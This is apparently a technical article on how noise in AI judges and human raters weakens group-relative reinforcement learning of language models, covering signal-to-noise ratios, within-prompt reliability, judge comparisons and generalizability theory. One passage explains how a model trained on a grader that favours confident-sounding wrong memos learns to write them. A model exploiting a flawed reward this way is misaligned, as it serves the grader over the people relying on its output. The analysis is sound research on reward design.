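Because the error rates are equal, the figures for 95% and 99% good responses are the same as for 5% and 1%. If the model goes from 1% good memos on a prompt to 99%, the SNR rises from 0.07 to 1.8 and then falls back to 0.07, although the grader never changes. Other prompts in the same batch will be at different points on this path. The same grader's SNR therefore varies across prompts and during training, so a single kappa from an agreement study can't describe all its values.

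Even with a perfect grader, training makes about 12 times less progress per step when 5% of memos are good than when half are, according to the mean-field equation. With the noisy grader, it makes about 19 times less, so noise widens the relative gap between hard and moderately difficult prompts.

When nearly all memos are bad, false positives cause most of the slowdown because they outnumber the genuine passes. At this stage, training with a grader that has no false positives keeps a relative speed of at least about √J, which is 0.89 for a J of 0.8. When nearly all memos are good, false negatives cause most of the slowdown. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the grader has no false negatives, but only to 1/t if it has some. A run with false negatives therefore falls further and further behind one without them.

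Neither error is therefore worse in general, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns against using its experiments with the two error rates to conclude that one is.

### Groups of eight

The √kappa result assumes large groups, but many training runs use groups of eight responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for a finite group. If k of G responses pass, the update is the difference between the average pull of the passes and that of the fails, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G. A unanimous group, in which all responses pass or all fail, gives no update. If 5% of answers pass, the average update in groups of eight is 0.54 times its large-group value. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44%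 of groups of eight would be unanimous.

A noisy grader splits some of those unanimous groups. Suppose all eight memos on a prompt are good, but the reviewer fails one by mistake. That memo gets an advantage of −2.65, the most extreme value that eight pass/fail verdicts can produce, and each of the others gets 0.38. If the reviewer had correctly passed all eight, the prompt would not have changed the model.

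Bay and Yearick's calculation can be extended to noisy verdicts by adding the chance that a pass is truly good. For the grader with a J of 0.8, this gives:

| Share truly good | Mixed groups, perfect grader | Mixed groups, noisy grader | Relative speed | Responses needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 34% | 70% | 0.72 | 4.0 times |
| 1% | 8% | 60% | 0.71 | 15.5 times |

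The relative speed falls much less than √kappa predicts because small groups also slow training with the perfect grader. When 1% of memos are good, a genuine pass would have an advantage of almost 10 in a very large group, but at most 2.65 in a group of eight.

The last column, however, is very close to 1/kappa (1.6, 4.0 and 15.2). At the 1% base rate, the noisy grader produces updates from nearly eight times as many groups as the perfect one, but only about one pass in twelve is genuine. The expected update is still 71% as large, but individual updates vary far more around it. Kappa is therefore a better guide to how much extra data a noisy grader requires than √kappa is to speed in small groups.

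Small groups also cause a problem unrelated to the grader. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that advantages computed from mixed groups are biased estimates of the true ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales them without removing the bias.

### When more training doesn't help

Up to this point, noise has only slowed training or increased the data it needs. Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that the share of bad responses falls towards zero as long as J is positive, even if slowly. When J is zero, good and bad responses pass equally often and the model drifts, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse.

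Kappa can't show which side of this threshold a grader is on, because its formula contains J squared. If half the memos are good, two independent reviewers who each grade 85% of all memos correctly have a kappa of 0.49, and so do two who each grade 85% incorrectly. That kappa converts to an SNR of about 1 for both pairs, but training on their grades moves the model in opposite directions at the same speed.

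Even with a positive J, noise can change where training ends if the trainer adds a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting version. A noisy reward counteracts the penalty less strongly, so training settles at a lower success rate. Under a formula from El Mansouri and colleagues, a model that starts with 20% good responses and has a penalty weight of 1 ends at a 68% success rate with a perfect grader and 55% with the grader whose J is 0.8. With a weight of 0.1, both rates are almost 100%, so the effect matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

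El Mansouri and colleagues propose estimating the grader's error rates from labeled examples and using them to correct the rewards. Their version without division by the standard deviation uses one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty but leaves the SNR unchanged. One of their reward models had a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 39%, which makes the multiplier 1.7. The correction raised a small model's accuracy on school math problems from 52.5% to 59.2%.

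Most versions of GRPO also use clipping, which limits how strongly an update can reward a change in a response's probability. Rad and colleagues find that clipping doesn't affect the average course of training when steps are small. El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping and found that it stabilizes updates but doesn't correct the bias from false positives and false negatives.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that all bad responses have the same chance of passing. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of good memos, 95% of bad memos that sound confident, and 5% of bad memos that sound hesitant. If the two kinds of bad memo are equally common, the overall false positive rate is 50% and J is 0.4, well above the threshold. But confident bad memos receive a higher average reward than good ones, so a model that keeps maximizing this reward will learn to write them.

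## Why can scores be reliable across prompts and noisy within one?

Group-relative training uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. In most agreement studies, raters grade responses to many prompts, and the analyst computes one coefficient from all the scores. That coefficient can be high because the raters agree about which prompts the model handles well, even if they can hardly tell apart the responses to any one prompt.

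Suppose two reviewers grade memos on 100 questions, with eight memos per question. Nearly every memo is good on easy questions, such as whether to renew a cheap software license, and weak on hard ones, such as whether to merge two hospitals. The reviewers' scores rise and fall together from question to question, but the advantages retain none of that agreement. It doesn't help with best-of-n selection either, where a model writes n responses to one prompt and a judge picks the one to use.

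### Splitting the variance

When a study covers many prompts, each score has an extra part:

score = overall mean + prompt effect + response effect + error

The prompt effect is how far the average true score on this prompt lies from the overall mean. The response effect is how far this response's true score lies from the prompt's average. A pooled coefficient counts both as signal:

pooled reliability = (prompt variance + response variance) / (prompt variance + response variance + error variance)

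within-prompt reliability = response variance / (response variance + error variance)

Adding some very easy and very hard prompts to a study therefore raises the pooled figure without making the raters better at comparing responses.

A trainer who has only the pooled reliability, rho, can estimate the other from w, the share of the observed variance that lies within prompts. Error makes up 1 − rho of the total. If errors are independent across responses, all of it lies within prompts, so

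within-prompt reliability = 1 − (1 − rho) / w

within-prompt SNR = w × (1 + pooled SNR) − 1

Suppose the memo reviewers have a pooled reliability of 0.90, and 17% of the variance in their scores lies within prompts. Error is 10% of the total variance, so 7% of the 17% comes from real differences between memos on the same question. Within-prompt reliability is therefore 0.07 / 0.17, or 0.41, and the SNR falls from 9 for the pooled scores to 0.7 within prompts.

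| Variance within prompts (w) | SNR if pooled rho is 0.80 | SNR if pooled rho is 0.90 | SNR if pooled rho is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 17% | impossible | 0.7 | 2.4 |

In the impossible case, the error (20% of the total variance) would exceed all the variance within prompts. If real data produce such figures, the errors aren't independent. For example, a reviewer who dislikes the whole idea of a merger may mark down all eight memos about it, and subtracting the group mean removes that error. If half of the error variance in the 0.90 example is shared in this way, error within prompts is only 5% of the total variance, signal is 12%, and the SNR is 2.4 instead of 0.7.

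It is better to measure within-prompt reliability directly. Two reviewers grade several responses to each prompt, and the analyst subtracts each reviewer's mean for that prompt from their scores. The correlation between the two reviewers' adjusted scores is the within-prompt reliability, provided the reviewers are about equally noisy and err independently. Many agreement studies don't allow this because they collect only one response per prompt.

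### How much of a reward varies within prompts?

For rubric rewards, the share can be small. Yazdani and colleagues sampled 48 responses to each prompt, drew groups of different sizes from them, and computed how much of the variance in the ordinary points-based reward lay within groups:

| Group size | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| 32 | 17.3% | 19.8% |

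The shares rise with group size mostly because deviations from a group's own mean understate the variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Dividing by that factor gives about 18% for medicine and 20% for science at every size. The shares are low partly because responses to the same prompt tend to meet and miss the same criteria. Depending on the data and the model, 52% to 80% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group.

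A low within-prompt share of variance, w, is harmful only if error is large relative to it. If w were 18% of the total variance and error were 1%, within-prompt reliability would still be 0.94. Only 1.3% of repeated verdicts from the judge that Yazdani and colleagues used differed from the consensus, so its randomness probably did little damage. More within-prompt variance doesn't necessarily make a reward better, because the extra variance may be error.

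Trained reward models also give very different average scores to different prompts, sometimes when human raters do not. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings of helpfulness. Differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores but about 0% of the variance in the human ratings. Training on pairwise preferences allows this because adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change how its responses compare. An analyst who reran such a model and computed a pooled ICC would count those constants as signal.

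### A correlation of 0.47 that falls to 0.27

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate responses, all from versions of Meta's Llama. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared each score with the response's stored reference label.

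Over all the responses, scores and labels had a correlation of 0.47. Within prompts, it was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two others:

overall r = √(B₁ × B₂) × between-prompt r + √(W₁ × W₂) × within-prompt r

B₁ and B₂ are the between-prompt shares of the two sets of scores, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-prompt shares. The weights are 0.77 and 0.22, which implies a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47.

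The formula also shows that pooling across prompts can make a judge look worse. If the average human rating is the same for every prompt, but differences between prompts account for 64% of the variance in a reward model's scores, the pooled correlation is only 0.6 (√0.36) times the within-prompt correlation.

Landesberg then had the judge choose the best of the four candidates, and measured its success as

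recovery = (average label of the judge's choice − average label of a random choice) / (average label of the best response − average label of a random choice)

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Landesberg shows that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation if scores are normally distributed and never tie, so the judge could be expected to recover at most about 27%. In the memo example, the correlation of a score with the true score is √rho. A trainer who relied on the pooled rho of 0.90 would expect to recover 95% of the gain from choosing the best memo, but choosing by the reviewers' scores would recover only 64%.

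The SNR implied by these correlations depends on how noisy the labels are. If the labels contain no error, reliability is the squared correlation, and the SNR is 0.29 overall and 0.08 within prompts. If the labels are as noisy as the judge and the two sets of errors are independent, reliability is the correlation itself, and the SNR is 0.89 overall and 0.36 within prompts.

The labels do contain error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where the data first appeared, describes them as single scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 at a temperature of 1, not human opinions. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge, which would mean that the model agreed this poorly with itself. That is doubtful, because Landesberg reports running the judge at a temperature of 0, which GPT-5 didn't offer at the time of the earlier paper, and because GPT-5 recovered 80% of the gain in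 a separate test on 40 prompts. The judge's scores may have come from a weaker model.

Fortunately, the main finding doesn't rest on that judge. Landesberg tried five others on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
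| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge does worse within prompts, but by different amounts, so the overall correlation doesn't rank the judges in the order of their within-prompt performance. Claude Sonnet 4 is ahead of GPT-4.1-mini overall but behind it within prompts. GPT-5.2 probably benefits from being closely related to the model that supplied the labels.

The gap was smaller on 512 math problems with 32 answers each, where differences between problems made up only 30% of the variance in correctness. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. The gap was larger in the test most like training, where a single model wrote all four candidates. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was 2%, but that test had only 24 prompts.

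### Ties

Within a prompt, Landesberg's main judge gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of pairs, while only 16% of the labels tied. The judge could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

A coarse scale reduces reliability more within prompts than across them. Suppose four memos on one question have true scores of 8.4, 8.1, 7.6 and 7.2, and a reviewer who makes no other mistakes rounds them to 8, 8, 8 and 7. With exact scores, the advantages would be 1.25, 0.60, −0.49 and −1.36. With rounded scores, they are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so training encourages the below-average third memo as much as the best one. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error variance of about 1/12. If true scores pooled over all questions have a variance of 4, the SNR is about 48. The variance among these four memos is only 0.21, which would give an SNR of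 about 2.5.

The number of levels may matter less than how evenly a judge uses them. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. The real judge also had about 20 levels, but its scores tied far more often than that small loss would suggest, presumably because it gave most responses one of a few scores. Rubric totals also tied in the groups of eight that Yazdani and colleagues studied, for 6% of medical pairs and 21% of science pairs.

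One remedy is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Where the separate scores had tied and the labels differed, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Some of the gain may be due to a change of judge, if the separate scores did come from a weaker model. When Landesberg used the same judge for both methods and compared all six pairs among four candidates, separate scoring did better. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% with scores and 12% with comparisons, and GPT-5 recovered 80% with scores and 69% with comparisons. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a fairer test of the two methods. The pairwise method also used about twice as many tokens.

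Averaging several scores also breaks many ties. Across 500 prompts, at least two candidates shared the judge's top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores reduced that to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 48% to 51%.

### The same judge on a narrower set of responses

The same judge also looks less reliable when the responses are more alike, an effect psychologists call range restriction. Similarly, for categorical verdicts, kappa falls when one verdict is rare.

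*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* demonstrates it with KR-20, a coefficient that needs only one judge and one round of verdicts. The study used short science answers, each with a checklist of ten elements that the answer either contained or didn't. Because the answers were assembled from prepared sentences, the correct verdicts were known exactly. For K elements,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the elements' variances / variance of the totals)

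If answers that contain one element are no more likely to contain the others, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the elements' variances, and KR-20 is 0. The more the elements occur together, the more the totals spread out and the higher KR-20 is. KR-20 therefore estimates how well the totals would match totals from another ten elements of the same kind. It treats the choice of elements as the source of error, and the formula doesn't separate the judge's mistakes from what the answers actually contain.

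In this study, the correct totals had a variance of about 4.7 and the elements' variances added up to about 2.5, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52. The verdicts of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave 0.52, although 4.7% of them were wrong. Converting 0.52 would give an SNR of 1.1 even if every verdict were correct. The two KR-20 values match partly by luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to fall on the same answers, which raised it again.

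A simulation then varied the spread of the answers and the judge's error rate separately:

| Chance that an answer contains a given element | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.7% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

With the error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers being judged. A judge with a 20% error rate on the most varied answers gets a higher KR-20 than one with a 4.7% error rate on moderately varied answers. The study criticizes earlier work for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on the spread of the responses.

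In Landesberg's data, each prompt also had a fifth response, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, but the judge remained just as poor at separating the other four. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of good and terrible responses will learn little about how well it will separate eight similar attempts by the same model.

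### As the responses grow alike

Training makes responses to the same prompt more alike, which lowers the SNR even with the same grader, but repeating a pooled agreement study may not detect the drop. The memo reviewers had a pooled reliability of 0.90. As fractions of the original total variance, differences between prompts account for 0.83, differences between memos on the same question for 0.07, and error for 0.10. If training halves the 0.07 and changes nothing else, the within-prompt SNR falls from 0.7 to 0.35, but pooled reliability becomes 0.865 / 0.965, which still rounds to 0.90.

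In several training runs, rewards within a group became more alike. In *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, the standard deviation of rewards within a group fell from at most about 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 after 350 steps. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on math problems in which the share of groups of eight with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late in training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) attributes such drops in variation to coarse rewards and to models that become more predictable, so that all attempts at a task succeed or all fail.

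Nearly identical rewards within a group are worse than identical ones, which only waste computation, because dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, error accounts for less than 1% of their variance. When it is 0.05, error accounts for 64% of the variance, and the SNR is 0.56. Many implementations add a small constant to the divisor, and *RC-GRPO* (2026) notes that this constant often limits the advantages in such groups. The constant helps only if it is large compared with the judge's errors.

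Once the variance of rewards within groups is close to the judge's error variance, more training on the same prompts will mostly fit the judge's errors. More grades per response or harder prompts may restore some signal.

### When the aim is to compare models

A judge that is poor within prompts can still be good enough to tell which of two models is better over many prompts. In the units of the memo example, suppose two models' true averages differ by 0.1. On one question, errors in the two scores give their difference a standard deviation of 0.45, much larger than the 0.1. Over 1,000 questions, the difference in average scores has a standard error of only 0.018, including random variation in both the memos and the grades, so the better model can be identified reliably.

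Landesberg and Narayan tested this with five systems and about 5,000 prompts. Average raw scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap judge, ranked 91% of system pairs correctly, and correcting the scores with some GPT-5 labels raised this to 94%. Two of the systems were the same model with different random seeds, so one of the ten pairs had almost no difference. When Landesberg compared the same judge with GPT-5.2, the within-prompt correlation between their scores was 0.29, and the judge recovered 2% of the gain from best-of-n selection.

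Averaging doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one system's style. In 50 repetitions, confidence intervals around the raw averages never contained the systems' true values. Even after correction, the judge overrated the deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst therefore needs some trusted labels for each system.

Pooled coefficients fit best when the scores are meant to measure differences between prompts. If models answer different prompts, or if a hospital wants to know for which kinds of question the memos are good enough to use, agreement about prompts is signal and the 0.90 is the right figure. When all the models answer the same prompts, differences in difficulty cancel out, and a high pooled coefficient is weaker evidence that the comparison between models is reliable.

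Choosing training data from a large pool also depends on comparisons across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used an older prompt set, in which human ratings do differ between prompts, and kept the 30% of responses that each reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human rating of the chosen responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a preliminary test, however, models trained on the two selections performed about equally well.

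## Which disagreements count as noise, and how are they measured?

Whether differences between prompts count as signal depends on what the scores are for. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and two colleagues set out in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, applies the same reasoning to every source of variation in a score. It splits the single error term of classical test theory by facet, where a facet is one source of variation, such as the rater, the wording of the instructions or the occasion.

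Brennan describes two stages. A G study (for "generalizability") collects scores while varying the facets, and estimates a variance component for each facet and each combination of facets. A D study (for "decision") then sorts these components into signal and error according to how someone will use the scores. Reviewers are a random facet if any competent reviewer would do, and the differences between them count as error. If the trainer wants one particular reviewer's opinion, the reviewer is a fixed facet, and that person's peculiarities are part of the true score.

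In Brennan's example, students write essays on three topics and two raters score each essay. Reliability is 0.74 if the topics stand for all the topics a teacher might have set, and 0.88 if only these three matter. The same scores therefore give an SNR of about 2.8 in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had seven AI models score email replies written by thirty students of Chinese. One model's score had a reliability of 0.65 as a measure of the reply itself (an SNR of 1.9), but only 0.29 as a measure of how well the student answers emails in general (an SNR of 0.4). The first SNR is the relevant one for training, because a reward is for the text the model has just written, while the second applies when someone uses a few emails to decide which of two models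 writes better.

### A full conversion for the memos

Suppose a G study of the memo reviewers gives these components, which add up to 1:

| Component | Variance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.45 | Some questions get better memos than others |
| Response within prompt | 0.15 | Some memos on the same question are better than others |
| Rater | 0.05 | Some reviewers are stricter |
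| Rater by prompt | 0.10 | A reviewer is stricter on some questions than on others |
| Residual | 0.25 | Reviewers react differently to a particular memo, or are inconsistent |

If the scores are used to compare memos across all questions, the prompt and response components are both signal and the other three are error. Reliability is then 0.60 and the SNR is 1.5.

For a group-relative advantage, only the 0.15 is signal. How much of the rest is error depends on who grades the group. If one reviewer grades all eight memos, subtracting the group mean removes the prompt, rater and rater-by-prompt components, which are the same for every memo in the group, and leaves only the residual of 0.25 as error.

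If a different reviewer grades each memo, the rater and rater-by-prompt components no longer cancel, and the error variance rises to 0.40.

| Use of the scores | Signal | Error | Reliability | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing memos across all questions, one rater each | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Within a group, one rater for the whole group | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Within a group, a different rater for each memo | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.375 |
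| Within a group, the mean of the same three raters | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.64 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the three reviewers' strictness still cancels because their average strictness is the same for every memo, and averaging their scores divides the residual by three. Using three different reviewers for each memo would take just as many reviews but give an SNR of only 1.1. A paper could correctly report the pooled reliability of 0.60, but a trainer who converted it to an SNR would get a value two and a half times too high for the second row and four times too high for the third.

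### Repeated runs of one judge

The run is the easiest facet to measure with AI judges, since anyone can send the same request again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* gets its ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 from such reruns, and it counts the 55.3% of score variance that lies between questions as real quality. But because only the run varied, anything that stayed the same across runs counts as quality, including a judge's tendency to score some kinds of question generously or to favour a certain style.

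The study's other results suggest that the SNR within a question is roughly 0.2, well below the 1.2 implied by the 55.3%. Each question had two answers, and their average scores differed by only 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini was. If these gaps are roughly normally distributed, the variance between answers to the same question is about 0.03 and 0.10 respectively, while the noise variance of a single score is about 0.36. The SNR would be higher if a few gaps were very large, or if the answers were more varied, since the study deliberately paired answers of similar quality. Even so, most of the variance attributed to "quality" must come from differences between questions.

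Some of the remaining 0.2 may not reflect quality either. On 7 of the 29 questions, the two judges preferred different answers or one called a tie, even after 50 comparisons each. Rerunning either judge would only confirm its preference.

### The wording of responses and instructions

A judge that always repeats itself has a rerun ICC of 1 and an infinite SNR. Gemini 3 Flash came close when Zheng and colleagues had it score each travel plan five times at temperature 0, with a variance of 0.00. They then produced 55 versions of each plan, changing the phrasing, layout or order of topics but not the content. The variance across versions ranged from 0.12 to 1.72 (a standard deviation of 1.3 points) on a ten-point scale, depending on the quality of the plan and the number of travelers.

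Two other judges did vary on exact repeats. Over all three judges, for good and middling plans serving eight people, the variance was 0.42 on repeats and 1.10 across differently worded versions. The 1.10 presumably includes the variance seen on repeats, so wording itself adds about 0.7.

Zheng and colleagues treat all of this as error because they assume that a person would give every version the same score. That is plausible for formatting but less certain for versions that move the evidence or reorder the topics. Those changes can make a plan harder to follow, so part of the variance may reflect real differences in quality. The remaining error stays in the advantages because each response in a group has its own wording.

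The judge's instructions, in contrast, are the same for the whole group. New instructions that make a judge harsher by the same amount on every memo therefore don't harm a numerical reward. Such shifts can be large. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that changing the rating scale moved a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points, and that detailed instructions lowered leniency on a classification task by 28.9 percentage points. With pass/fail rewards, even a uniform shift in leniency matters, because it changes which memos pass.

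Instructions also affect which response wins, and this effect doesn't average out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. To find out how much of such a change is due to the wording, a researcher has to know how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured this for the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to difficult prompts. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts, and asking the judge for only a label raised that share by 28.2 percentage points.

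Technical settings can matter in the same way. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as a combination of model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving software, and counts a change in any of them as a new judge. Keeping them all fixed during a training run removes this variation from the rewards, but another reasonable setup might still have rewarded different responses.

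### The choice of judge

Different judges usually disagree far more than repeated runs of one judge do. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI judges scored conversations in which a model gives emotional support. The spread between repeated runs of a judge averaged 0.095, compared with 1.44 between judges, a 15-fold gap. If these figures are standard deviations, the variances differ by a factor of about 230.

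On either reading, ten runs of one judge would remove at most about 6% of the combined noise, while adding a second judge would halve it. The two kinds of noise were also almost unrelated (correlation 0.05), so a judge's consistency on a conversation does not predict whether other judges would agree. Some of the spread between judges probably comes from differences in strictness, which would cancel within a group.

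Brennan gives a similar example with human raters. In a school science test, five tasks and three raters gave a reliability of 0.70, while ten tasks and one rater gave 0.80 with fewer grades. Averaging reduces only the components that involve the facet being averaged, so it helps to know which facet is noisiest before collecting more grades.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured nearly the same components as in the memo example. Five AI models answered each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times. The same five models then acted as judges and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The last two columns convert the components for a single judge's score:

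| Model that wrote the answers | Prompt | Response within prompt | Judge | Residual | Pooled SNR | Within-prompt SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0 |

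The within-prompt SNR assumes that one judge scores the whole group. Each judge's strictness on particular prompts would then cancel, but the residual here includes it, so the SNR is somewhat too low. Still, for the two models at the bottom, the judges found no consistent differences between ten answers to the same question. Zhu and colleagues explain this by more capable models giving more uniform answers. The scale may also have been too short, since Gemini gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10.

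To compare models fairly, Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of every model's answers. Every model's average then contains the same mix of strict and lenient judges. Rotating judges within a GRPO group would be a mistake, because a judge of different strictness would score each response, as in the memo example with an SNR of 0.375. A trainer who uses several judges should rotate them between prompts or have all of them score every response in the group.

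Differences in raters' strictness may also be the smaller part of the problem. When Song and colleagues had AI raters score stories, these differences had a variance of about 0.04, while the raters' differing reactions to particular students and stories had a variance of about 0.4. Subtracting a group mean leaves most of the variance from those reactions in place.

### The criteria in a rubric

Scoring a memo on separate criteria can reduce noise in the total. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on each criterion are independent and have the same variance, the error variance of the weighted average is

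error variance of one criterion / M_eff, where M_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

M_eff is the effective number of criteria. Five equally weighted criteria count as five, but if one criterion has 60% of the weight and the other four have 10% each, they count as 2.5. The rubric's SNR is M_eff times that of a single overall score that is as noisy as one criterion.

The independence assumption is doubtful when a judge scores every criterion in one reply, as in Bhattarai and colleagues' setup, because a good impression on one criterion can easily carry over to the next. They note that correlated errors don't average out. Adding criteria to an existing rubric also helps less than the formula implies. If memos that do well on one criterion do no better on the others, averaging shrinks the real differences between memos as fast as it shrinks the noise.

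A rubric doesn't always make scores steadier. For Gemini 3 Flash and plans for eight people, Zheng and colleagues found that a rubric with fixed weights cut the score variance across rewordings from 1.57 to 0.82, while a yes/no checklist raised it to 2.22.

Whether the choice of criteria is a source of error depends on what the reward is for. If the rubric completely defines a good memo, its criteria are fixed and their choice adds no error. If the rubric is one of many checklists the reviewers might have written, the part of a memo's score that depends on which checklist was used is error, and KR-20 treats it that way.

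More precise criteria can make judges agree much more closely. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges could count things instead of forming an impression, the standard deviation between strong judges fell by 85%. It hardly changed for a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and Huang and colleagues conclude that better instructions can't make up for a lack of ability.

But agreement on a countable substitute for quality may not be agreement about quality. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study that classified television programs by violence, using rules designed for high agreement. The raters agreed, so their ratings would have had a high SNR in a G study, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

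### Differences in what people value

Suppose half the reviewers want cautious memos and half want bold ones. The first half give a cautious memo 9 and a bold one 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both memos average 6, so their true scores are equal and the SNR is zero. Adding more reviewers won't raise it, even though every reviewer has a strong opinion and might give exactly the same scores next month.

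Kraus and Kroll argue that how researchers treat such disagreement should depend on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement means someone has miscounted. Classifying images leaves some room for reasonable disagreement. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's own experience and beliefs, so they want researchers to keep the disagreement and analyze it. A majority vote would hide it, and a model trained on the result would learn the majority's view as if it were fact. For the memos, whether the text states a cost has one right answer, while whether a risk is worth taking depends on what the reader values.

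One reason to treat disagreement as error is that GRPO requires a single number per response. If one system has to serve everybody, that number should represent the average, and an individual's taste is a deviation from it. This was the situation in the film-recommendation experiment, where averaging over everyone who replied improved training. Subjective ratings also contain mistakes. Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every label in a subjective task is equally valid, because people still get tired, lose attention and misread instructions.

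Generalizability theory can accommodate both positions if the trainer decides whose judgment the reward should represent. Suppose some reviewers grade the same memos again a month later, and the residual variance of 0.25 consists of 0.10 for stable personal reactions to particular memos and 0.15 for inconsistency. If the reward represents reviewers in general, both components are error, and with a signal variance of 0.15 the SNR is 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. If the system writes for one particular reviewer, that person's stable reactions are part of the signal, and the SNR is (0.15 + 0.10) / 0.15, or about 1.7.

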